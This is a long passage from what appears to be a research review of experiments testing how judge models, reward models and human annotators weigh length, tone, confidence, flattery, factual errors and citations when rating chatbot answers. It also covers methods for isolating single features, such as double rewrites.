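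Hu and colleagues interpret this as a stronger length bias in weaker models, but a simpler explanation is that Llama 3 8B often did not penalise repetition. A judge that favoured length itself would prefer the pasted answer to the single copy, and Llama 3 8B did so on only one of the six datasets, by 51.5% to 48.5%. It also rewarded the more detailed answers less than GPT-4 did, at 58.6% against 66.3%.

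The toxic and illogical answers have an average entropy of 0.59 in the Llama results and 0.57 in the GPT-4 results. The two judges may therefore have evaluated different answers, which would complicate comparing them.

Recent work gives more reason for caution about relying on a single judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five newer judge models compare responses in 4,000 Arena votes and rank the nine chatbots involved. They measured how closely each ranking matched the human one with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest value, possibly in part because its reasoning was turned off. Three of the five judges also favoured responses from their own developer's models more than the voters did.

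In these rankings, swapping one capable judge for another can change conclusions about which chatbot is better, though a judge that disagrees with voters isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-4's penalties for tone or repetition may likewise be particular to GPT-4, although the rankings don't involve deliberately degraded answers.

More importantly, Hu and colleagues never showed the degraded answers to people. Their 25 human raters compared other answers, including concise and detailed ones. People might penalise abuse more than GPT-4 does, or miss a fallacy that it detects, so the table of win rates is evidence only about judge models.

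### Concise, detailed and "enhanced" answers

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues tried to change information mass without changing desirability. They told GPT-4 either to keep to the most important points or to cover every relevant aspect thoroughly. The concise answers were less than a third as long as the normal ones and won 16.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while the detailed answers were about a third longer and won 66.3%. On the other datasets, concise answers won 8.8% to 22.2% of comparisons, and detailed ones won 56.2% to 76.8%.

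GPT-4 judged a brief answer to be about as bad as one that said everything three times. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much detail each prompt called for. Because the instructions did not mention desirability, the researchers assumed that it stayed the same.

There is some evidence that judge models choose longer answers more often than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human choices between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of them (59%), it chose the longer answer where people had chosen the shorter one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 248 of its 432 disagreements (57%). The imbalance is modest and does not show that the longer answers were worse.

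Hu and colleagues then combined the two ideas in a "Quality Enhancement" prompt. It tells the model to act as an expert, explore the topic in rich detail, keep every part relevant and logical, and be accurate. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.00% to 70.16%. Other models gained as well:

| Model | Normal, AlpacaEval | Quality Enhancement, AlpacaEval | Detailed, average of six datasets | Quality Enhancement, average of six datasets |
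|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.3 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.3 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 37.4 |

A few sentences of instruction changed GPT-4's score by 20 points on a benchmark meant to compare models, without adding to the model's knowledge. The prompt asks for accuracy, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

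The last two columns cast some doubt on the explanation for the gain. If relevance and logic add to the effect of detail, the combined prompt should do better than the prompt that asks only for detail. It did for the three weaker models, by six to ten points. For GPT-4, it did worse on four of the six datasets and slightly worse on average. Most of GPT-4's improvement could therefore have come from detail alone.

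### Desirability and information were never crossed

Hu and colleagues conclude that desirability and information mass are independent, because faults lowered the win rate when entropy was nearly constant, and detail raised it when the instructions did not ask for a change in desirability. These results show that both kinds of change affect the win rate, but they do not establish that the effect of one is the same at every level of the other.

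Testing independence would have required combining the conditions, for example by asking for abusive answers that were also concise or detailed. On AlpacaEval, detail raised utility by 0.68 units and toxicity lowered it by 3.13. If the two effects add up, a detailed toxic answer would be 2.45 units below a normal answer, and the utility formula predicts that it would win about 8% of comparisons. Toxic answers of normal length won 4.2%.

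Adding detail to a toxic answer might lower its win rate further if GPT-4 used the extra length for more insults, or raise it well above 8% if the added help made up for the rudeness. In an answer with errors, extra detail could either hide a false claim or give the judge more chances to notice it. None of the published win rates can distinguish these possibilities.

### Newer judges and milder faults

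Later researchers have tested related faults on newer judges, often with milder changes than those of Hu and colleagues. Padding is the best studied of these faults. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two versions of Gemini 2.5 and a Llama 3.3 judge favoured answers with added filler, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so those that penalised or ignored filler were not simply biased towards short answers.

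The most recent judges seem to penalise padding more. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two older judge models and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers reach the correct result, but one is clearer and more coherent. They counted a judge as biased if padding wrongly changed more than 5% of its verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occur when it judges the same pair twice and allowing for statistical uncertainty.

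By this standard, padding the better answer affected all five 2026 judges and neither of the two older ones. Padding the worse answer affected one of the older judges and none of the 2026 judges. The newer models thus tended to mark down padded answers, whereas earlier researchers had mostly worried that judges would reward padding.

This may not be a bias. The better answer in each pair was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding could easily remove that advantage, so a judge that changed its verdict may have been right.

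The same researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Developers have begun to use them as cheap judges. When the better answer took on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers still reached the correct result, so the drop was due to tone, even though these tones were much milder than the abuse GPT-4 was told to produce.

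Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied ordinary answers in *Reliability without Validity* and found, by contrast, almost no correlation between difference in length and verdict for any of 21 judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest correlation was about 0.01. But some ordinary answers are longer because they contain useful detail, and others because they contain filler. If judges reward the detail and punish the filler, the two effects could cancel out.

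*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the original experiment for milder differences in quality. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Their instructions varied six qualities together, including depth of analysis, precision and clarity of reasoning. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good version to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Practising lawyers, who also judged the answers, preferred the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

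These win rates leave much more room for disagreement than the 3% to 13% in the earlier experiment. But Yang and colleagues did not hold length constant at first, and the higher-quality version was also longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the lower-quality answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs they had seen in their original form. The win rate of the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

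The researchers use a simple model to separate the influence of length, $L$, from that of everything else, $Q$:

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

Solving the two equations gives about 13 percentage points for $L$ and 7 for $Q$. If both answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. These estimates assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions were no better or worse in other respects. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the relevant law. The 95% interval for $Q$ is also wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

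## Rewriting one feature at a time

An instruction to write badly usually changes several features of an answer together. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers can take a finished response, change only that feature and see how the annotator's score or choice moves. They call the altered version a counterfactual, because it represents the response as it would have been with that one difference. The procedure has four steps:

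1. Pick a feature, such as jargon, and a response that has it or lacks it.
2. Reverse the feature. Usually a language model does this, under an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Run a manipulation check to make sure that the feature changed and the rest of the response did not.
4. Give both versions to the annotator, and average the difference in scores, or count the choices, over many pairs.

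It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing anything else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) includes a film review whose author gives the worst films a 2 instead of a 1 to be kind. GPT-4o made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best" but left the rating of 2, so the new version contradicts itself. If a reward model gave it a low score, the contradiction could be the reason.

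The result can also depend on whether the annotator scores each version separately or chooses between them. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs in which one answer looked good but did not follow the instruction. All five were right more often when they scored the answers separately. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right 78% of the time with separate scores and 68% with direct comparison. On ordinary pairs, four of the five did better with direct comparison. Placing two nearly identical texts side by side draws attention to whatever differs, so experiments that rely on choices may overstate how much a feature matters in everyday use.

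### Checking the rewrite

Some checks on a rewrite are simple measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines why two Gemma judge models scored the same texts differently. One set of rewrites cut 24 texts to a median of 69% of their length while preserving the numbers in them. Another removed hedges and emphasis but kept 98% of the length. Neither set detectably changed the gap between the judges' scores. Without the length measurements, this null result might have meant only that the rewriter had failed to shorten anything.

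Counting words and numbers cannot show whether an edit preserved the meaning, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked three people to compare scientific claims with edited versions, without telling them which was which. In one batch of 46 edits, a model had added supposedly harmless padding. For 67.4% of these edits, most annotators judged that the padding had changed how much was claimed. Phrases such as "as is well known" assert something, even though they look like filler. Revising the model's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

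Even then, one annotator usually thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped both types of edit that added length. This suggests that careful readers may not be able to agree on when a longer text is otherwise the same.

They then asked seven judge models whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, such as a change of format, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time, and strengthening a quantifier changed it 44.5% of the time. A judge model whose verdict stays the same after a rewrite may therefore have failed to detect the change, rather than being unbiased. The result also makes it harder to treat confidence as purely a matter of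 appeal, because a claim that is firmer than its evidence allows is less correct.

### Accidental changes

Language models often change how certain a text sounds when they reword it, even when nobody asks them to. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 mini measured these changes, and its ratings matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did.

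Unintended changes during rewriting are a serious problem for experiments on appeal. A model that turns a paragraph into a list may also drop a "may" or a "could", and annotators may then prefer the list because it sounds more confident.

Annotators may also react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the effect of the gender swap is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a neutral paraphrase that alters about as many words. They studied answers to questions, but the same control would suit judge models, whose verdicts can also change for trivial reasons.

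### RATE: comparing two rewrites

Reber and colleagues try to cancel the rewriter's side effects rather than prevent them. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), rewrites the response to reverse the feature, then rewrites the result to restore it. It compares these two rewrites with each other, not with the original. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

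Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewriter's version of response $y$ with the feature present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$), and let $R$ be the reward model's score. For prompt $x_i$ and response $y_i$, the estimated effect of the feature is

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1))-R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the feature}\\[4pt] R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))-R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

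RATE's overall estimate is the average of $\delta_i$ over all the responses.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then put typos only into the reviews that did. Two of their reviews received these scores:

| Original review | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
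| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives effects of −2.0 and 0, or −1.0 on average, because GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening. RATE compares the last two columns and gives effects of 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average, close to the true value of zero. Across the whole dataset, the other two estimates became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

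On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for other features that long responses tend to have.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The method would fail, for instance, if making an answer firmer removed a valid caveat and softening it put the caveat back. The two versions would then differ in correctness, and the estimate would include the effect of that difference.

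Side effects can also build up over repeated rewrites. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, Belem and colleagues found that certainty had increased in 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Suppose each rewrite adds enough confidence to raise the score by 0.2. RATE's estimate would be 0.2 too high for responses that had the feature at the start, because the version with the feature has been rewritten twice and the version without it only once. It would be 0.2 too low for responses that lacked the feature. The errors cancel if the dataset contains equal numbers of both, but not if all the responses had the feature at the start or all lacked it.

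### *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to compare models with people on length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 queries for each feature. GPT-4o answered every query, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and rewrote it again to remove the feature. Three people then judged each pair of rewrites. Crowd-workers judged four of the features, and the researchers themselves judged vagueness because the questions were technical.

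The four tested reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. On structure, the reward models' choices largely matched people's. Three judge models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly.

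The results for jargon also show why controlled pairs are useful. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary responses, but when the researchers added it to an existing answer, people mostly disliked it.

The human figures are more reliable as averages than as judgements of single pairs. For length, 89 pairs had a clear majority, and the raters' agreement score was 71.9%. The score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so all three raters agreed on only about 16% of those pairs. Some of the measured disagreement between models and people must therefore be noise in the human votes.

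The paired answers also differ in content, not just style. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol. The instruction for adding vagueness asks for a broad overview, and the one for reversing it asks for depth on a single point, so the two versions cover different material. The printed instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery, presumably because of a copying error. Every answer also went through the rewriter in the same order, so any side effects that build up would not cancel out. The results show which version people and models preferred, but not whether the versions were equally correct.

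Bharadwaj and colleagues propose repairing reward models with more training data. They take existing pairs of responses in which neither has the unwanted feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and train the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of repair, but first has a model identify the unwanted features.

The extra training reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs on average, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery, though these changes could also be due to chance.

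Even before the training, the reward models chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened the gap. This is a failure by the researchers' measure, but only if reward models should share people's liking for flattery.

### Fixing correctness first

The cleanest recent tests use questions with known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. To test the effect of expressing doubt, they added the fixed phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer instead of having a model rewrite it. This left the answer and its correctness unchanged.

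Adding the phrase to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing that answer over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the phrase. This is strong evidence that reward models can favour a confident wrong answer over a correct one that expresses uncertainty. It does not show that people would do the same, and most real responses are more complex than a short answer with a stock phrase.

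To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with an expanded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. The oldest reward model did no better than chance on the pairs of similar length but usually chose the expanded answer, so it was rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models instead chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected. The small Llama model that expanded the answers may also have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the penalty.

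Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a list of numbers, $h$, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists for answers with and without the unwanted feature and scaled the difference to length 1, which gives a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from every response:

$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

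The repair reduced the penalties for doubt and the errors due to length, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a point of 70.1%. In a related test with labels of low, medium or high confidence, the full repair more than doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness for one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, where confidence had been a useful signal. The repair also failed for agreement with the user, because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

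All these experiments test features that the researchers already suspected. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidates and refine them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with invented content or redundant spacing, a feature few people would have thought to test.

### Choosing a method

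To study correctness directly, researchers can insert an error into an otherwise intact answer or pair a prompt with a good answer to a different prompt. The table compares these two methods with the others.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it may disturb | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write differently | The prompt and, with care, the length | Content, correctness and tone together | Does the annotator penalise this broad kind of fault? |
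| Duplication | Every claim and its wording | Length and redundancy | Does length help when it adds nothing? |
| Inserted error | Tone, layout and nearly all the wording | Correctness, and sometimes consistency with the rest of the answer | Does the annotator penalise a false claim? |
| Rewrite | The topic and most of the content | Certainty, spelling, fluency and possibly correctness | Which version does the annotator prefer, side effects included? |
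| Double rewrite | The same, plus side effects common to both rewrites | Anything that builds up or depends on the direction of the rewrite | How much does the feature itself change the score, on average? |
| Mismatched answer | The answer's fluency, layout and factual statements | Its relevance to the prompt | Does the annotator check that the answer fits the question? |

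## Experiments in which people judge errors, confidence and presentation

Human annotators often overlook factual errors in chatbot answers, and several experiments suggest they miss more when the answer sounds confident. A confidence label or a list of references can also make a wrong answer seem more trustworthy without changing its claims. Most of these experiments collected ratings of single answers rather than choices between two, so their results can't be converted directly into win rates.

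### Which errors lower the overall score?

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a single quality score reflects the errors in a response. They collected 900 responses to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models from 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowd-workers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Another group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error:

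- harmful or offensive content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misstatement of something in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers used separate groups because filling in a checklist can influence the score a person gives. The checklist group also gave overall scores, and their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did.

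To estimate how many points each kind of error cost, Hosking and colleagues used a lasso regression. In its usual form, this method chooses the weights $\beta_k$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i-\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k e_{ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

Here $s_i$ is the average score of response $i$, $\beta_0$ is the expected score of a response without errors, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the response contains error $k$ and 0 otherwise. The last term, with $\alpha=0.01$, pulls every weight towards zero, so an error keeps a non-zero weight only if it has a clear effect on the score.

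Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusal lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

The method pulls the weights of rare errors further towards zero. If errors occur independently, it reduces the weight of an error found in a share $q$ of responses by $\alpha/(q(1-q))$. Crowd-workers marked factual errors in about 6% of responses and refusals in about 2%, so the method lowered the weight for factual errors by roughly 0.18 points and the weight for refusal by 0.54. Refusal still ranked highest, so the method did not cause its ranking above factual errors. An error in 1% of responses would have to lower the score by a full point before it received any weight. Harmful content was about that rare, so its zero weight doesn't show whether people mind it.

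The crowd-workers who marked errors had instructions to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, but those who gave the overall scores did not. The scorers may have noticed the factual errors and forgiven them, or never noticed them, so the small weight for these errors doesn't show that people are indifferent to facts.

### Irrelevant answers also seem less factual

To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators rated this mismatched response below the other one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

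The mismatched answers also served as an experiment, because pairing an answer with the wrong question makes it irrelevant without changing whether its claims are true. Annotators correctly marked these answers as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and they did not mark more repetition or refusals. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

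Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors, which would be a case of the halo effect. Some of the extra factual errors could have arisen without such bias. If the request is about a kettle and the mismatched answer says that "it" holds two litres, a reader may think "it" means the kettle, and the claim may then be false. This can't explain the extra self-contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

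Given this result, the popular remedy of asking annotators about correctness separately, instead of asking for one overall verdict, may not be enough. Their answers may still depend partly on whether they liked the response.

### Assertive errors

Hosking and colleagues then had five models write 1,500 responses to the same kinds of request. The models had hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, be cautious and uncertain, use complex language, or use simple language, and one set of responses was written without any such instruction. As before, one group of crowd-workers scored the responses and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers labelled the errors in 300 responses themselves, as a standard for checking the crowd-workers' labels.

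| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowd-workers | Factual errors according to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd-workers ranked the three levels of assertiveness by number of errors in exactly the reverse order of the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. Complexity made little difference to the errors they reported.

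The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that crowd-workers caught, assuming that they never marked a true claim as false. That share corresponds to the detection rate $d$ in the earlier model, in which an appealing wrong answer wins $(1-d)p$ of its comparisons with a plain correct one. The model's estimate of $d$ assumed that appeal doesn't affect detection, and these results are evidence against that assumption. With $p$ at 0.7, a fall in $d$ from 57% to 9% would raise the wrong answer's win rate from 30% to 64%.

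The size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers' percentages are consistent with errors in 14 of 57 assertive responses and 6 of 48 cautious ones. With those counts, the crowd-workers' shortfall was 17 percentage points larger for assertive responses, with a standard error of about 8. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they labelled the errors, and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

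More importantly, the instructions changed what the responses claimed. Asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, its response included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of responses without a special instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining responses still differed in their errors. A cleaner test would present the same false claim firmly to some annotators and hesitantly to others.

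Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Annotators who reward an assertive tone would produce such a correlation, but so would annotators who find good answers more convincing. A third feature could also affect both ratings. For instance, refusals are both hesitant and unhelpful, so including them would create a positive correlation even if annotators didn't care about tone.

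The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled them. Assertive responses received slightly higher quality scores than responses without an instruction, and cautious responses received the lowest. But since the cautious instruction also made responses shorter and less helpful, we can't attribute the whole difference to tone.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. They treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF can increase assertiveness more than quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that RLHF caused the difference.

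### Planted errors against short answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how planted factual errors, brevity and bad English affect judgements of answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the number and severity of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length. They then checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended faults. Some major errors were obvious, such as one answer's advice to manage stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

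Wu and Aji collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowd-workers and the same number from each of two judge models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. Every type of answer starts at 1000, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

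| Type of answer | Crowd-workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
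| Correct with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd-workers penalised brevity more than factual errors. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. Based on their ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. The corresponding figure is 31% for the experts, 40% for Claude-1 and 21% for GPT-4.

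Bad grammar had the opposite pattern. The experts strongly preferred an ungrammatical correct answer to a well-written one with major errors, while the crowd-workers were nearly indifferent. Both judge models preferred the well-written answer with errors. The models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current judge models, but it is a clear case in which models and people disagreed about presentation.

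The crowd-workers' ratings all lie fairly close to 1000, which could mean that many workers chose carelessly. But careless choices would shrink the effects of both length and errors, so they would not explain why length mattered more. The experts' ratings are less precise because each type of answer appeared in about 33 of their comparisons, so a rating could easily be off by 60 points.

Wu and Aji also asked annotators to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The crowd-workers still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). GPT-4 rated them 746 and 1158, so it could tell them apart. Yet in its overall verdicts, GPT-4 had ranked long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, sometimes after noting errors as it explained its choice. In the terms of *JudgeProfile*, the crowd-workers seem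 to have had a problem of perception and GPT-4 one of prioritization. Asking about accuracy separately can help with prioritization, but it did little for annotators who had not noticed the errors.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) added factual errors, fake references and rich formatting to answers, and found that both people and judge models were vulnerable to these changes, to varying degrees.

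### Confidence signals on the same answer

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came closer to varying confidence alone. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a correct or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase about whether sources agreed.

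Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. Correct and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence signal affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did, and its effect did not differ significantly between correct and wrong answers.

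Both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant who saw a high-confidence signal would give a higher rating than one who saw a low-confidence signal about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. The small effect of correctness is more worrying. On average, participants rated the wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale, even though one of those answers gave a starting dose five times too high.

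Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. Trust also fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence signal, by 0.57 points on average compared with 0.41. Participants cared about correctness once they knew it, which suggests that the signals had mainly affected their guesses about accuracy.

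*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people making decisions with advice from an AI system. They were more confident in their decisions when the advice was correct, but the system's stated certainty mattered more, accounting for about 12% of the relevant variation in their confidence, compared with about 3% for correctness.

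Signs of uncertainty can also lower trust in an answer as a whole. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans, using Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions about public affairs. Participants trusted the answers less when coloured highlighting showed how certain the system was of each passage. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the stated confidence is high or low. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because every highlighted answer marked at least some passages as uncertain. Adding green highlights for high certainty reduced the loss of trust.

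### Is a firm tone a useful cue?

An annotator who can't check an answer may reasonably judge it by its tone if firm answers are more often correct. In current chatbots, tone is only weakly related to correctness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who relied on tone would have missed about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

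An annotator who always picks the firmer of a correct and a wrong answer, and picks at random when they sound equally firm, will be right about 56% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so tone is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. Many of the questions came from specialist fields that most participants knew little about. With ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the probability that the model had assigned to its own answer, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

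Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. An annotator influenced in this way would favour the longer answer without valuing length itself.

### Citations and explanations

Unlike tone, references give readers a way to check an answer, but many people seem to trust them without opening them. Li and Aral found that adding reference links raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators likewise treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

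Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people looked at the citations in a chatbot's answers. The 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links from other people's questions.

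People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, possibly because a link taken from someone else's question is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an invented link on the right topic.

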